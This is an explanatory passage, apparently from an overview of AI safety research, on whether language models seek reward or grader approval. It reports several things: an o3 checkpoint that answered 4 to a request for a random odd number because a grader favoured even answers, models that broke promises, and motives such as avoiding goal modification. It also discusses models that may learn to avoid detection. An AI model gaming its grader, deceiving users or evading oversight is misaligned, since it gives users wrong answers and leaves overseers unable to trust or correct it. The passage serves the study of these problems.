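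### Approval, reward or something else

A model that follows its grader may not want reward for its own sake. For instance, it might seek approval to avoid having its goals modified, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possible motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of the reward received. During training, all of these motives would lead a model to please its grader.

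A model that thinks about graders is not necessarily a reward-seeker either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, points out that a model might reason about its oversight and then ignore the grader's preferences or act against them.

Some individual cases look like the choice in Turner's definition. In one, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows that such choices occur, but not how often. The checkpoint also only chose an answer the grader would reward, whereas Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent would have taken control of the reward signal itself.

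### Systems that do what people intended

Some trained models still pursue the intended outcome when the signal rewards something else. The early o3 checkpoint kept its promise 60% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Part of this may be a side effect of the documents, which contain a lot about honesty and lowered the rate of broken promises whichever belief the model held about the grader.

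The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership. In all four sets of tasks, it sided on average with the leadership against the grader. So training can produce a model that follows its developers when it believes the grader wants something else. However, this version learned from examples in which a model had followed the leadership's preferences, not from reinforcement by a grader. The researchers suspect that so little training instils surface patterns more than deep preferences.

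Good behaviour in an ordinary test is weaker evidence, because the model may recognise what the test is for. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict between grader and users in the prompt, one model sided with the users, as intended, but explained that it did so because graders would reward that.

METR has a similar worry about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the openness suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.
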